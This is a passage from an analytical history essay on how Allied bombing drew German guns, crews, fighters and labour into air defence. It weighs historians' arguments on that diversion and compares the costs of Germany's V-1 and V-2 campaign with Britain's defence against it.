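| Fit for the front | 300,000 | 1 | 300,000 |
| Unfit for the front but able to work full time | 300,000 | 0.5 | 150,000 |
| Schoolchildren and others with little other war work | 289,000 | 0.1 | 28,900 |
| Total | 889,000 | | 478,900 |

On these assumptions, the net diversion is about 54 per cent of the gross figure. If only 100,000 of the crew members were fit for the front and the other 200,000 belonged in the second group, the net diversion would fall to about 379,000. But Germany was very short of skilled workers by 1944, and if everyone in the second group was worth as much in a factory as a soldier was at the front, it would rise to about 629,000. The estimate therefore depends on what the older men could do as well as on how many boys there were.

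The guns were easier to use elsewhere than their crews were, because the 88 mm flak gun was also a powerful anti-tank weapon. According to CIH's *German Industrial Effort*, a page on a history website, some Germans wanted to move guns and ammunition from home defence to the anti-tank defences in the east, but the growing damage to German cities prevented it. Posters in RyanCrierie's thread say that many flak units already in the east did fight tanks. One of them argues that Germany might never have built its larger 105 mm and 128 mm flak guns without the bombing. If so, Germany lost whatever its factories would have made instead.

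Moving even some of the fighters east would have mattered. If a third of those in the west had gone east in January 1944, the eastern share would have risen from 17 to about 40 per cent. In June the Soviet army attacked Army Group Centre, the main German force in Belarus. Hollis reports that 50 of the 100 German fighters there went back to Germany before the battle, leaving 50 against 2,318 Soviet fighters.

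Ehlers says the aluminium used in flak fuses would have been enough for another 40,000 fighters, roughly the number of aircraft of all types that Germany built in 1944. That figure is an upper limit, since a fighter also needs an engine and many hours of skilled work. Ehlers adds that shortages of pilots and fuel would have severely limited the use of extra fighters.

Germany was so short of trained pilots and fuel that most of the extra fighters would have sat on the ground. Hollis reports that Germany lost 489 trained fighter pilots in May 1944 and trained only 396 new ones. The new pilots had flown operational aircraft for about 60 hours, compared with 225 for British and American pilots. Production of aviation fuel was 170,000 tons a month until April 1944, then fell to 52,000 in June and to nothing by March 1945.

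But the bombing offensive caused much of the shortage of fuel and experienced pilots. Allied bombers hit the fuel plants, and their escorts killed many of the pilots. Net diversion is what the aluminium would have been worth without the bombing, when Germany would have had more of both. Speer said that German fuel production could have met the country's needs in 1944. The shortages are a good reason to doubt that Germany would have gained much by scrapping its flak while the raids went on, but a much weaker reason to count the aluminium as worthless. Doing so would lower the estimate of the bombing's burden on Germany as the bombing did more harm.

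### What the defence achieved

Hollis gives the usual estimate that 88 mm guns fired about 16,000 shells for each bomber they brought down. A post on Yarchive, an archive of internet discussions, attributes an estimate of 4,000 to von Renz, a German flak general. Vannoy reports that flak shot down 201 heavy bombers of the American Eighth Air Force in June 1944. That would have taken about 3.2 million shells by the usual estimate and about 800,000 by von Renz's.

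In the same month, German fighters shot down only 80 of the Eighth's bombers. Before 1944, fighters had caused most of the Eighth's bomber losses. Vannoy credits flak with helping to bring down more than half of the Allied aircraft lost, and Ehlers also says gunners shot down more aircraft than fighter pilots did.

Flak could help protect a target even when it shot down no bombers. The Yarchive post explains that batteries stood in rings about two miles from a target so that their shells would burst among the bombers during the final run and spoil their aim. An 88 mm shell took about 20 seconds to reach 20,000 feet, during which a bomber flew about a mile, so the gunners had to predict where it would be. A poster in RyanCrierie's thread, drawing on Westermann, thinks even the Germans undervalued flak because they judged it by the number of aircraft it destroyed.

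The British Bombing Survey concluded that flak was not very lethal even when the guns were most numerous, and blamed poor radar control. Nijboer, in *The Eighth Air Force vs The Flakwaffe*, quotes this conclusion as an example of official histories playing down flak. Both views could be right if the survey judged flak by the number of bombers it shot down, since a gun can protect a factory without destroying many bombers.

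German defences had their larger success early, when they inflicted such heavy losses on daylight raids that the RAF switched to night bombing, in which its crews could find nothing smaller than a town. In 1943 heavy losses also forced the Americans to cut back their daylight raids. Harrison and Voth measure how long this success lasted by the tons of bombs Bomber Command dropped for every aircraft it lost. The figure was barely 50 tons for most of 1941 and 1942, rose towards 100 in 1943, and reached almost 500 in the autumn of 1944, after long-range escorts had broken the German fighter force.

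It is probably impossible to know how much damage the defence prevented, and *The Age of the World Wars, 1914–1945*, an economic study of the bombing, explains why. A statistician estimating the effect of flak on raids against aircraft factories, for example, would have only 43 months of data. Flak, searchlights, fighters, navigation, escorts and crew training were all changing over those months, so there are too few observations to separate their effects. The total damage is also uncertain, because the Germans repaired or moved the factories quickly.

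### The attacker's bill

The offensive was also very expensive for the Allies. *Britain 1939-1945*, Fahey's doctoral thesis at the University of Sydney, puts Britain's spending on aircraft, airfields, bombs, fuel and the recruitment and training of crews at £2.78 billion, or about 12 per cent of the wartime military budget. Fahey thinks Britain could not afford this, and that it was a major cause of the country's poverty after the war.

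Fahey also gives an average cost of £2,911 per operational sortie, which can't be right, because at that rate £2.78 billion would have covered 955,000 sorties. *Bomber Command, World War II (1939-45)*, a discussion on an aviation forum, gives about 336,000 bombing sorties and 18,700 minelaying sorties, and lists 955,000 as the tons of bombs dropped. The £2,911 is therefore almost certainly the cost per ton of bombs dropped, and a sortie cost nearly £8,000.

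His figure of £5,914 for every German civilian killed implies 470,000 deaths. With the American survey's estimate of some 300,000 deaths, the figure would be about £9,300, and American bombs killed some of those people. Not all the money went on attacking German cities and industry, because about a fifth of Bomber Command's tonnage fell on troops, defences and V-weapon targets.

About 125,000 aircrew served in Bomber Command, and 55,573 of them died. Hollis writes that more than 158,000 British and Americans died in the whole offensive, but that number matches total casualties, which include the wounded and captured. *The Age of the World Wars* reports that Bomber Command lost 1,128 bombers between October 1943 and March 1944, when it was attacking Berlin.

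Germany lost about as many aircraft as the Allies, by Harrison and Voth's count, but the Allied aircraft were more valuable and carried more men. In 1943 German air commanders calculated that they could win with losses like these on both sides. They did not account for how much more easily the Allies could replace their losses.

The money figures don't give a cost-exchange ratio, because Fahey's total covers only Britain and the German shares are mostly of guns and ammunition. Headcounts allow a rough comparison. At their peak, the Allied air forces had 1.3 million airmen and supporting servicemen in combat commands. Overy's figure of 889,000 German defenders is about 0.7 for each of them. Adding Speer's 1 to 1.5 million people in air raid precautions and repair raises the ratio to between 1.5 and 1.8. Neither ratio includes the workers who built the bombers or the guns, and some of the Allied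 men were supporting armies.

The Allied spending figure needs the same conversion from gross to net as the German one. *The Age of the World Wars* argues that the Allies should have put more resources, and much sooner, into long-range fighters to protect the bombers. If that is right, they could have put some of the resources they spent on unescorted raids to much better use in the same air war.

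## Whether that spending counts as an effect of bombing

During the war the Allies judged their bombing largely from photographs. *BDA*, a history of bomb damage assessment (Ehlers, 2005), describes how Spitfires and Mosquitos photographed targets after a raid and analysts at bodies such as the Central Interpretation Unit and the Ministry of Economic Warfare worked out the effects. Their reports helped the targeting committees decide what to recommend next. But a photograph could show a factory's roof and not the machines under it, which bombs damaged much less. It also couldn't show that an anti-aircraft gun in the Ruhr would otherwise have been in Russia.

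Intercepted German messages, known as Ultra, gave the Allies some idea of what Germany was moving. Ehlers reports that by November 1942 they showed German aircraft leaving the Eastern Front for France to fight off raids on the submarine bases. The raids achieved little because the bombs could not get through twelve feet of concrete, yet the aircraft never went back to Russia. Lewis Powell, who handled Ultra for the American bomber commander Carl Spaatz, said in 1987 that British area bombing had been effective in disrupting communications and tying up German personnel.

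When the New York Times reported that bombing had halved production in the Ruhr, Hitler ordered that nobody contradict the report, because he wanted the Allies to believe it. American investigators later estimated that Ruhr production fell by about 10 per cent during the RAF's 1943 attack on the region's steel industry.

### What the surveys measured

The American government set up the United States Strategic Bombing Survey in 1944. Its *Summary Report (European War)* (1945) relies mostly on production records, which the surveyors checked by questioning German officials and managers. They wanted to know how far output fell after a raid and how soon it recovered. In ten cities bombed before the autumn of 1944, output fell moderately and largely recovered within a few weeks.

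The summary gives diversion very little space. The surveyors accepted that the lesser campaigns drew some resources away from essential war production, but thought the "substantial cushion" in the German economy kept this effect small until the last months of the war. They had found idle machines, factories working a single shift, and large stocks of goods.

The surveyors found one loss from defensive measures in the records. The German government made steel producers log the causes of lost production, and in 1943 air-raid alerts caused more of these losses than bomb damage did. In another passage, which *The Age of the World Wars, 1914–1945* quotes, the surveyors went much further and judged that bombing would have been worthwhile even if it had only forced the aircraft industry to disperse.

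The economist John Kenneth Galbraith, one of the Survey's directors, took a harsher view of its findings. In his memoirs he called the attacks on ball-bearing and aircraft plants costly failures. He also wrote that the campaign had cost the American economy far more in output than it cost Germany, although America could afford it.

According to Ehlers, Churchill allowed the British Bombing Survey Unit only a modest study, and nobody published the results until the 1990s. The Unit compared Germany's actual arms output with an estimate of what it could have produced. With early 1942 set at 100, potential output reached 406 in the first quarter of 1945, while actual output had fallen to 182. That gap includes the effects of lost territory and general collapse as well as bombing. Wartime analysts had drawn economic conclusions from pictures of wrecked cities, but the Unit found no evidence for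 those conclusions for most of the war. It thought the main effects of the attacks were military.

Arms output is an awkward measure of diversion because it includes the weapons built to shoot at bombers. Germany's record aircraft total for 1944, which critics often cite to show that bombing failed, includes all the fighters it built to defend itself. Meilinger reports in *Winged Defence* that bombers fell from over half of German aircraft production in 1942 to 18 per cent in 1944, when single-engine fighters made up 65 per cent. Fighters are smaller than bombers, so the switch also made the total look better. An index of arms output has the same problem if it includes flak guns, since it would rise as the diversion grew.

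### Guns as a sign of a plant's value

An attacker can also use the locations of the enemy's anti-aircraft guns to decide what to bomb. A defender usually knows its own economy better than the attacker does, and it never has enough guns to protect everything, so it should put them around the places whose loss would hurt it most. An attacker who sees the guns can infer which places those are.

This inference would have been correct at Leuna, the largest of the synthetic oil plants that were Germany's only source of aviation fuel. It had many guns and an effective smoke screen, and American crews thought it the most dangerous assignment of the air war. But the Allies didn't need the guns to find it, because American planners had already listed 27 oil plants as targets in August 1941. If many of the guns arrived only after the attacks began in May 1944, they would have shown which plants the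 Allies were already bombing.

An attacker could also watch how the enemy reacted to a raid. After the raids on the ball-bearing factories at Schweinfurt in 1943, the German government gave one official unlimited priority to requisition men and materials. In 1944 it gave Edmund Geilenberg similar powers to save the oil plants, and he used as many as 350,000 men. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey found no evidence that the ball-bearing raids had any measurable effect on essential war production, while output from the synthetic oil plants fell from 316,000 tons a month to 17,000 by September 1944. An intelligence officer who knew only about the emergency powers would have thought the two attacks equally harmful.

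The outcomes differed because countermeasures could do more for bearings than for oil. The bearing manufacturers had stocks, could disperse their machines, and had four months without a raid on Schweinfurt. Geilenberg's men repaired Leuna just as energetically, and had it partly working about ten days after the first raid and at 75 per cent of capacity in early July. But a synthetic oil plant was too large and complex to disperse easily, and the bombers came back whenever production resumed. In both cases the reaction was decent evidence of the harm the Germans expected if they did nothing, but poor evidence of the damage that would remain after they responded.

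The defender can also conceal what it values. Secret minutes of Germany's Central Planning Committee show officials worrying that the Allies would discover how vulnerable the electricity supply was. The Allies left the power stations largely alone, partly because they believed the grid could switch power between areas. The Survey concluded that this was a mistake. A defender with such a secret has a reason not to put guns around its most important plants.

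### The case for counting the diversion

Sebastian Cox asks why, if bombing had no significant effect on the German economy, Germany moved forces badly needed at the front to protect the home country. Ehlers finds the question hard to answer, but it assumes that defensive spending is evidence of a threat's effect. Moving the forces shows at most that German leaders expected serious harm, which they certainly did. After the Hamburg raids of July and August 1943, Speer told Hitler that more such attacks might bring the war to a rapid end. The attacks continued, but the war lasted almost two more years. Speer may have been too pessimistic, or the extra guns and fighters may have prevented some of the harm he expected.

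In an interview with Laurence Rees, Biddle says bombing led Germany to take guns it could have used against Soviet tanks and point them at British and American bombers. That helped the Red Army whether or not the Germans had judged the danger well. She puts more weight on other results of the bombing, especially the defeat of the German air force before the Normandy landings.

Meilinger, a retired US Air Force colonel, gives the largest total. He counts 4.5 million people whom bombing kept from other work, two-thirds of them repairing damage, and asks what would have happened if they had been building tanks or waiting in France for the invasion.

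| Work | People | Type of loss |
|---|---|---|
| Repairing damaged factories | 2 million | Mostly residual damage |
| Replacing civilian goods destroyed by bombs | 1 million | Residual damage |
| Moving factories underground | 0.5 million | Countermeasure |
| Making and manning air defences | 1 million | Countermeasure |

The full 4.5 million workers are a fair measure of the burden of bombing if the figures are right, but only 1.5 million of them were working on defence. Meilinger also says the total was 20 per cent of the German workforce, but *The Age of the World Wars* gives a civilian labour force of 35.9 million, including foreign workers and prisoners, which would make the share about 13 per cent.

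He says that in April 1944 Germany had only 300 fighters in the west and 500 in the east. He presumably leaves out those based in Germany itself, where most of the diverted fighters were. Without them, his figures seem to contradict his case, because they show most of the fighters facing the Soviets.

Richard Overy and Adam Tooze argue mainly from the state of the German economy. Overy, whom Ehlers quotes, finds it "fundamentally implausible" that almost 2.5 million tons of bombs did not seriously weaken a tautly stretched industrial system. Beyond this argument from plausibility, he describes how the damage spread. Bombing interrupted supplies unpredictably, so firms had to carry larger stocks, a defensive cost that no air-defence budget includes. Tooze mainly argues that direct damage from the RAF's attacks on the Ruhr in 1943 stopped the growth of German arms production. His evidence that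 the economy was already short of steel and components also matters for diversion, because those shortages made every gun and gunner assigned to air defence more valuable elsewhere.

In *How the War Was Won*, Phillips O'Brien looks at where each country's production went. Germany put far more into aircraft and air defence than into the tanks used in the famous land battles, so he thinks historians should give the air war much more credit for Germany's defeat.

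Ehlers would add the V-2, because he thinks British bombing led Hitler to support it. The bombing may well have caused that spending, but the rocket was for retaliation and protected nobody, so the spending wasn't defensive.

### What the Allies paid and gave up

Galbraith's point about cost is the simplest objection to this case. If the Allies spent more on the bombers than Germany lost, they may have had little reason to be pleased about Germany's spending on guns.

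Meilinger replies that the bombers were cheap. *Winged Defence* puts Bomber Command's share of the British war effort at 7 per cent. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Bogus Charges Against Airpower* (2002), a later version of the same argument, puts heavy bombers at $9.2 billion, or 5 per cent of American spending on armaments. The American figure covers the purchase of the aircraft, including those that went to the Pacific, but not crews, bombs, fuel, airfields or escorts. The British figure is well below Fahey's 12 per cent of the military budget, which includes airfields, fuel and training.

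A better reply is that one side could afford the same loss more easily than the other. Suppose an attacker with an income of 300 spends 30 on bombers, and a defender with an income of 100 must spend 20 on guns in response. The cost-exchange ratio is 0.67, so the attacker spends more. But the attacker gives up a tenth of its income, while the defender gives up a fifth. In a long war of production, the attacker might reasonably accept that trade.

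It should accept only if it has no better use for the 30. *The Age of the World Wars*, by Jurgen Brauer and Hubert van Tuyll, calls the Survey's "paid its cost" argument illogical for this reason. Brauer and van Tuyll suggest that the Allies might have broken through in France sooner with more fighter-bombers, which could also have supported the armies. They also quote the historian Alan Levine, who finds it hard to see how any other use of the resources could have hurt Germany as much in the same time.

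At least some of the bombers would have been better used to protect convoys. In the spring of 1943, warships and long-range patrol bombers together raised German submarine losses to catastrophic levels. The Eighth Air Force's raids on submarine bases and building yards, its main targets since the previous November, had accomplished little. Arthur Harris, the head of Bomber Command, nevertheless complained whenever anyone took bombers from him to protect convoys. But the Allies could not have used the whole bomber force over the Atlantic, so this example doesn't show what they should have done with the rest.

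This objection concerns whether the Allies chose well. Germany's spending on guns could be an effect of the bombing even if the Allies had a better way to spend their money.

### An argument made after the disappointment

Brauer and van Tuyll notice that historians of the campaign tend to concede that bombing fell short of the high hopes for it, then add that it at least forced Germany to spend heavily on air defence. The original aim was far more ambitious than tying down guns. At Casablanca in January 1943, Allied leaders told the bomber forces to destroy Germany's military, industrial and economic system and to undermine its people's morale.

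People who choose their measure of success after seeing the results can usually find a flattering one. If Germany had sent its guns to Russia and left its cities undefended, airmen could have claimed their own low losses as a success instead.

Some people saw the value of diversion before the war ended. The Ultra intercepts recorded the movement of aircraft in 1942. When Jimmy Doolittle took over the Eighth Air Force around the end of 1943, he found a sign in his fighter commander's office stating that the fighters' first duty was to bring the bombers back alive. He replaced it with one stating that their first duty was to destroy German fighters. From then on, the bombers served partly as bait. In 1931, H. A. Jones had already made the diversion argument about German airships, so nobody invented it to rescue Bomber Command's reputation. The argument's late appearance is a good reason to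 check its figures carefully, but it doesn't affect whether they are accurate.

### Whether fewer bombs would have drawn the same guns

A force can tie down defenders by existing, as long as the enemy believes it might attack. If a small bomber force would have drawn the same guns, diverting those guns can't justify most of the bombing.

The economists' argument from diminishing returns makes this objection more precise. Brauer and van Tuyll treat destruction as the product of several inputs:

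destruction = f(bomb tonnage; attacker's other inputs, defender's inputs, chance)

Besides tonnage, bombing damage depends on factors such as the attacker's navigation, escorts and training; the defender's guns, searchlights and fighters; and chance, including the weather. If only tonnage increases, each extra ton should eventually destroy less than the one before. The attacker can offset this by improving another input, such as navigation, so that the same tonnage does more damage.

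In November 1944, for example, the Allies dropped 32,542 tons of bombs on fuel plants, nearly three times as much as in December, but the shortfall in aviation fuel was almost the same in both months. By then production was so low that there was little left to destroy, but the Allies had to keep bombing to prevent repairs.

Their example from the aircraft industry is much weaker. They measure each month's lost production in 1944 against the July peak of 4,219 aircraft. By that measure, 2,356 tons of bombs coincided with a loss of 1,774 aircraft in January, while 9,296 tons coincided with a loss of only 1,185 in April. But the industry was still expanding in January, so output would probably have been below July's level even without bombing.

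They apply the argument to damage, but it may apply even better to diversion. Flak's share of the German weapons budget was about the same in 1944 as in late 1941, although British bomb tonnage had grown nearly fifteenfold. Even if Germany was buying three times as much flak by then, it was buying only about a fifth as much per ton of British bombs. Most of the later bombs seem to have led Germany to buy few extra guns. The Survey similarly found that the same tonnage would have lowered morale most if the Allies had spread it over as many places as possible in light raids. Such raids might also have made Germany buy the most guns per ton of bombs.

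Weak raids may have been enough to make Germany spend on flak, but they did not lead it to put more emphasis on fighters. In 1941, when Germany was already spending heavily on flak, the chief of its air staff opposed building more fighters. Germany put more emphasis on them only after the heavier raids of 1943, a decision the Survey attributes to the attacks on aircraft factories.

The winter of 1943–44 offers a partial test of whether the threat of bombing alone could keep German fighters at home. After heavy losses over Schweinfurt in October, the Americans sharply cut back daylight raids beyond the range of their escorts. German fighters did not return to the Eastern Front, and the share of them stationed there had fallen slightly by January. This would be expected if the threat alone was enough, but the RAF was bombing Berlin at the time, so they had another reason to stay.

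A force that stayed at home also could not have destroyed the German fighters assigned to defend against it. American escorts claimed to have destroyed more than 1,100 fighters in each of the first three months of 1944, and the United States Strategic Bombing Survey judged that German fighter opposition had ceased to be effective by spring. The claims are probably too high, but German air force generals in France said they had only 80 operational aircraft to oppose the D-Day landings.

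### Adding diversion to damage

The last objection is that Germany bought the anti-aircraft guns because it expected bombing to do damage. If German leaders had known for certain that the bombs would always miss, they would have sent the guns to the front. The diversion therefore depended on the threat of damage, although defenders of bombing often present the damage and the diversion as separate achievements, so that the diversion still counts even if the damage was disappointing.

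It's still correct to add damage and defensive spending when both are measured in the same war, as we did to get the invented city's loss of 38 in the first section. But we can't assume that one number would stay the same if the other changed. The city's damage would have been 100 instead of 20 without the guns, and it would have bought no guns if there had been no prospect of damage.

Defensive spending depends less closely on actual damage than the objection implies. Germany, for example, moved aircraft to protect its submarine bases even though the raids on them did almost no damage. German commanders were responding to the harm they feared, and they could keep fearing it for a long time without seeing much of it. If bombing everywhere had been as harmless as it was at the bases, they would presumably have noticed eventually.

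Bomb damage could also reduce the defence. The oil plants made most of Germany's synthetic nitrogen, which was essential for explosives. After the Allies bombed them, shells became so scarce that flak crews had orders to fire only at aircraft attacking the installation they were protecting, and only if they were sure of a hit. Anyone who measured the bombing's effect by the amount of gunfire would have concluded that the bombers were doing less harm, even though the bombing was partly responsible for the reduced gunfire.

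Adding defensive spending to lost production can also count the same loss twice. Meilinger cites Speer's figures for the tanks and aircraft that Germany planned but failed to build in 1944, then lists the labour and materials that went into air defence. If Germany failed to build some of those tanks because the steel and workers had gone into flak guns, both lists include the same resources. The size of the shortfall also depends on how ambitious the plan was.

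### The war without the bombers

People who disagree about whether bombing diverted German resources often agree on how many guns Germany devoted to air defense, but they compare the actual war with different alternatives. Suppose the Allies spent 100 on bombers, which cost Germany 60 in damage and diversion together, and that spending the same 100 on other forces would have cost Germany 70. Bombing then cost Germany 60 compared with a war in which the Allies left the money unspent, but saved Germany 10 compared with a war in which they spent it on the other forces. Both figures are correct, and further research on German gun crews would not settle which comparison matters.

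In asking about the 4.5 million workers, Meilinger imagines Germany without the bombing but doesn't say what the Allies would have done instead. Brauer and van Tuyll imagine the Allies using the same resources in other ways, so they credit the bombers only with what those alternatives could not have done. Biddle doubts that all of these alternatives were politically possible. Britain and America did not want large standing armies, and she thinks they would have relied on ships and aircraft in any case. The realistic alternative she describes is a shorter-range air force that would have won control of the air over a limited area, covered a landing and then moved forward with the troops. Such a force would also have made Germany keep guns and fighters in the west, so without the heavy bombers only part of the diversion would have disappeared.

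Tooze's alternative uses the same bombers against different targets. He regrets that Harris turned from the Ruhr to Berlin in late 1943, because he thinks further attacks on the Ruhr would have done more harm. Germany would have needed much the same air defences in either case, so the choice between the two plans depends almost entirely on the bombing damage.

The answer depends as much on what Germany could have done without the bombing as on what the Allies would have done instead. The American surveyors thought Germany had plenty of spare capacity, so the resources it spent on defence would have added little to production. Overy and Tooze think its economy was already fully stretched, so those resources would have added a great deal.

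The answer may differ for machines and people. Brauer and van Tuyll report that only a fifth to a quarter of the main arms plants worked a second shift, so making flak guns probably didn't take many machines away from other work. Workers were much scarcer. Some 7.5 million foreigners and prisoners were replacing men at the front, and the number of German women at work could hardly have gone higher. If Germany could have released its gunners and the workers who supplied them, the fit ones could have gone to the front and many of the others could have run idle machines. The spare capacity that led the surveyors to dismiss diversion would therefore have made those people more valuable.

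## What the V-weapons made the Allies spend

In the summer of 1944 Germany was attacking from the air, and this time Britain had to pay for the defence. The V-1 flying bomb was a small pilotless jet aircraft carrying 850 kilograms of explosive. It held a fixed course at up to 400 miles an hour, and a counter in its nose put it into a dive after a set distance. The V-2 was a rocket with a one-ton warhead. It came down faster than sound, so nobody heard it before it hit. Neither weapon could reliably hit anything smaller than a city.

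Germany fired 10,492 V-1s at Britain, according to Air University's *The Evolution of the Cruise Missile*, and about 2,400 of them reached London. The V-1s killed 6,184 civilians and seriously injured 17,981. V-2s killed another 2,754. Johnson's RAF journal article, *The V-Weapons Offensive*, puts the number killed or seriously injured by both weapons at 24,165, but the V-1 casualties alone add up to that number.

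The Allies called their campaign against both weapons Crossbow. According to *The Army Air Forces in World War II*, the American official history, it ran from the spring of 1943 until Germany surrendered. Photographic aircraft and agents looked for factories and launching sites for bombers to attack. Fighters chased V-1s in flight. Anti-aircraft guns fired shells with proximity fuses, which explode near the target, and barrage balloons held cables across the V-1s' path. British intelligence also sent Germany false reports of where the bombs were landing.

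### The bombers

The Allied strategic air forces sent 36,795 aircraft against V-weapon targets and dropped 102,491 long tons of bombs, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's separate report on the V-weapons. These raids were a small part of all the bombing in the war, but they came in bursts, so their share depends heavily on the months chosen.

| Period | Bombers | Share of sorties | Share of tonnage | Given by |
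|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole war | Strategic air forces | 5.6% | 6.8% | United States Strategic Bombing Survey |
| August 1943–August 1944 | Strategic air forces | 13.7% | 15.5% | United States Strategic Bombing Survey |
| July–August 1944 | Eighth Air Force and Bomber Command | 20.4% | 27.8% | *The Army Air Forces in World War II* |
| January 1944 | All missions | 38% | – | Johnson |

All of these measure gross diversion. The Survey judged the real diversion "very much less" than its statistics suggested. It found only two days between December 1943 and September 1944 on which the Eighth Air Force diverted a substantial effort from visual attacks on Germany. Visual bombing needs a clear sky over the target, so crews sent to the French coast when cloud covered Germany gave up little.

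That test probably understates the net diversion. It covers only the Eighth, which flew 4,266 heavy-bomber sorties against V-weapons in July and August 1944, while Bomber Command flew 11,577. It also leaves out targets outside Germany. In the weeks after D-Day, V-weapon sites took precedence over French railway bridges, marshalling yards and fuel dumps, unless the battle urgently required attacks on them. A raid on a V-weapon site could therefore make it easier for the German army in Normandy to get its supplies, even if it took nothing away from the campaign against Germany.

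The air commanders thought they were giving up a lot. On 29 June 1944 Carl Spaatz, the senior American airman in Europe, wrote to Eisenhower that attacks on launching sites could not be decisive enough to justify diverting the strategic bombers. Eisenhower, the supreme commander, ordered the same day that the sites keep their priority. In July Arthur Harris claimed that the diversion was helping to undermine most of what Bomber Command had done in the previous three years. He had also complained about lending bombers to protect convoys, so his protest is weak evidence of how much the diversion took from the bombing campaign.

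### The bill

A wartime British study tried to compare all the costs on one scale. Its results, summarised by Air University, set Germany's cost for the V-1 campaign at 1 and assume 8,000 launches.

| Cost to the Allies | Relative to Germany's cost |
|---|---|
| Damage and lost production | 1.46 |
| Bombing | 1.88 |
| Fighter interception | 0.30 |
| Static defences | 0.16 |
| Total | 3.80 |

The attack cost the Allies 3.80 times what it cost Germany. Defence alone cost 2.34 times as much as the attack, and this is the cost-exchange ratio. Damage and lost production make up the other 1.46. Air University estimates that including the defence of the continent and all the German costs would lower the total to about 3.

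On these figures defence cost more than damage, which fits Johnson's view that the diversion of resources was arguably the greatest effect of the V-weapons. But the figure for bombing is gross, so it includes spending that may not have taken resources from other operations. Fighters and static defences come to 0.46, so diversion exceeds damage only if more than about 53 per cent of the spending on bombing was a real loss to other operations. If the Survey was right that the real diversion was very much less than the statistics suggest, the damage was probably the larger loss.

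The line between damage and the cost of countermeasures is also blurred. Johnson reports that nearly 1.5 million people had left London by September 1944 and that the attacks cut the city's war production by an estimated 25 per cent. Some workers had fled, while others were exhausted or stayed at home to repair their houses. Output lost because people fled is a cost of a countermeasure, but the British study counts all lost production as damage. Counting some of it as a countermeasure cost instead would help Johnson's case.

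### What the money bought

Bombing took four-fifths of the defence money and seems to have achieved very little once the V-1s were flying. Between 12 June and 14 July 1944, heavy bombers dropped about 40,400 tons on V-weapon targets, and the defenders plotted 2,934 V-1s. Over the next month the bombers dropped about 28,700 tons, and the defenders plotted 2,667. *The Army Air Forces in World War II* concludes that the summer's raids reduced the rate of fire very slightly, if at all. The Germans were launching from small, well-camouflaged ramps, but late in June some bombers were still attacking the older, abandoned "ski sites", named after their ski-shaped buildings.

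The defences in Britain did much better. Fighters, guns and balloons brought down 3,957 of the 7,488 V-1s that the defenders observed. If those had got through and done as much harm as the others, the damage would have slightly more than doubled. On the British study's scale, fighters and static defences cost 0.46 and prevented about 1.6 of damage. This estimate is rough, partly because a V-1 shot down over land could still explode.

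Much of that return came from using guns better. In mid-July Roderic Hill, who commanded Britain's air defences, ordered the heavy guns to the coast. They were in place within four days, although the whole move involved 23,000 people and some 60,000 tons of supplies and equipment. The guns destroyed 17 per cent of their targets in their first week there and 74 per cent by the end of August. The number of heavy guns in the coastal belt rose much less, from 376 at the start of July to 592 in early August.

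New American radar, better aiming equipment and practice all helped, as did proximity fuses, which were about five times as effective as the older types. Together they sharply raised k, the effectiveness of the defence in the earlier model, so judging the defence by the number of guns would miss most of the improvement. Balloons were less useful. Britain had about 2,000 by mid-August and lost some 630 during the campaign, and they brought down 232 V-1s.

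The raids before June 1944 may have achieved more for the effort than the later ones. Hill (1948), in *Air Operations by Air Defence of Great Britain and Fighter Command*, a despatch printed in The London Gazette, says that bombers had dropped 3,216 tons of bombs on the ski sites by the end of 1943. About the same weight fell on London in an average fortnight of the Blitz. By D-Day the ski sites were in ruins. Johnson cites an estimate that Crossbow delayed the V-weapons by three to six months, long enough for the Normandy landings to go ahead on schedule.

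A much shorter delay would have offset the cost of the early raids. *Analysis of Anglo-American Air Effort against Suspected Flying-Bomb and Rocket Targets*, an appendix to the British official history, shows that 24 per cent of the tonnage dropped on flying-bomb targets up to September 1944 fell before the first V-1 attack. If costs were proportional to tonnage, those raids cost about 0.45 on the British study's scale. The main V-1 campaign did 1.46 of damage in 80 days, so at that average rate another 25 days would have done slightly more damage than the raids cost.

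But Germany may have had too few V-1s to start any sooner. It had provisionally planned to open fire in mid-December 1943, yet mass production began only in the spring of 1944, and the regiment that launched the missiles did not have its equipment until late May. If the missiles were going to be late anyway, wrecking the ramps did not delay the attack. The estimate of three to six months therefore holds only if bombing also delayed production.

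### Bissell's comparison with the Blitz

In early December 1944 the American general Clayton Bissell compared 2¾ months of V-1 attacks with 12 months of the Blitz to show how cheap the V-1 was for Germany.

| | V-1 | Blitz |
|---|---|---|
| **What Germany spent** | | |
| Sorties or launches | 8,025 | 90,000 |
| Tons of bombs | 14,600 | 61,149 |
| Tons of fuel | 4,681 | 71,700 |
| German aircraft lost | 0 | 3,075 |
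| German aircrew lost | 0 | 7,690 |
| **What the attacks did** | | |
| Buildings damaged or destroyed | 1,127,000 | 1,150,000 |
| People killed or injured | 22,892 | 92,566 |
| Casualties per ton of bombs | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| **What the defenders flew and lost** | | |
| Allied sorties | 44,770 | 86,800 |
| Allied aircraft lost | 351 | 1,260 |
| Allied aircrew lost | 805 | 2,233 |

The first two lines can't both be right for the V-1, because together they imply that each missile carried 1.8 tons of explosive, and its warhead weighed less than a ton. The total weight of explosive was nearer 6,700 tons, so the V-1 caused more than three casualties per ton, about twice the rate of the Blitz. Bissell's error made the weapon look less lethal than it was. The V-1's advantage is clearer in the line on fuel, which the German air force was running out of in the summer of 1944.

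The table's zeros for V-1 losses are misleading. It counts wrecked bombers as losses but not the 8,025 missiles, all of which were lost when they flew. Allied bombs must also have killed some of the people at the launching sites. The V-1 spared aircrews only when it was launched from a ramp, and Germany launched about 1,600 from bombers, about 400 of them by early September. It lost 77 of these bombers, or about 5 per cent of the launches if that figure covers them all, compared with the table's loss rate of 3.4 per cent for the Blitz.

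The Blitz column covers 12 months, but the night bombing of British cities lasted about eight, so the total must include some of the daylight fighting of 1940, when the Germans were trying to defeat the RAF. Attributing all those losses to the bombing of cities makes the V-1 look better by comparison.

Duncan Sandys, the MP in charge of defence against the V-1, gave the press figures in September 1944 that partly confirm Bissell's results. Time's *The Score for Robots* reports his count of 5,817 dead and 17,036 seriously injured in 80 days, a total within 40 of Bissell's casualty figure. But Sandys counted 870,000 damaged houses, which is 257,000 fewer than the number of structures in Bissell's total, and other buildings seem unlikely to account for the whole difference. Some damaged buildings may appear in Bissell's total more than once.

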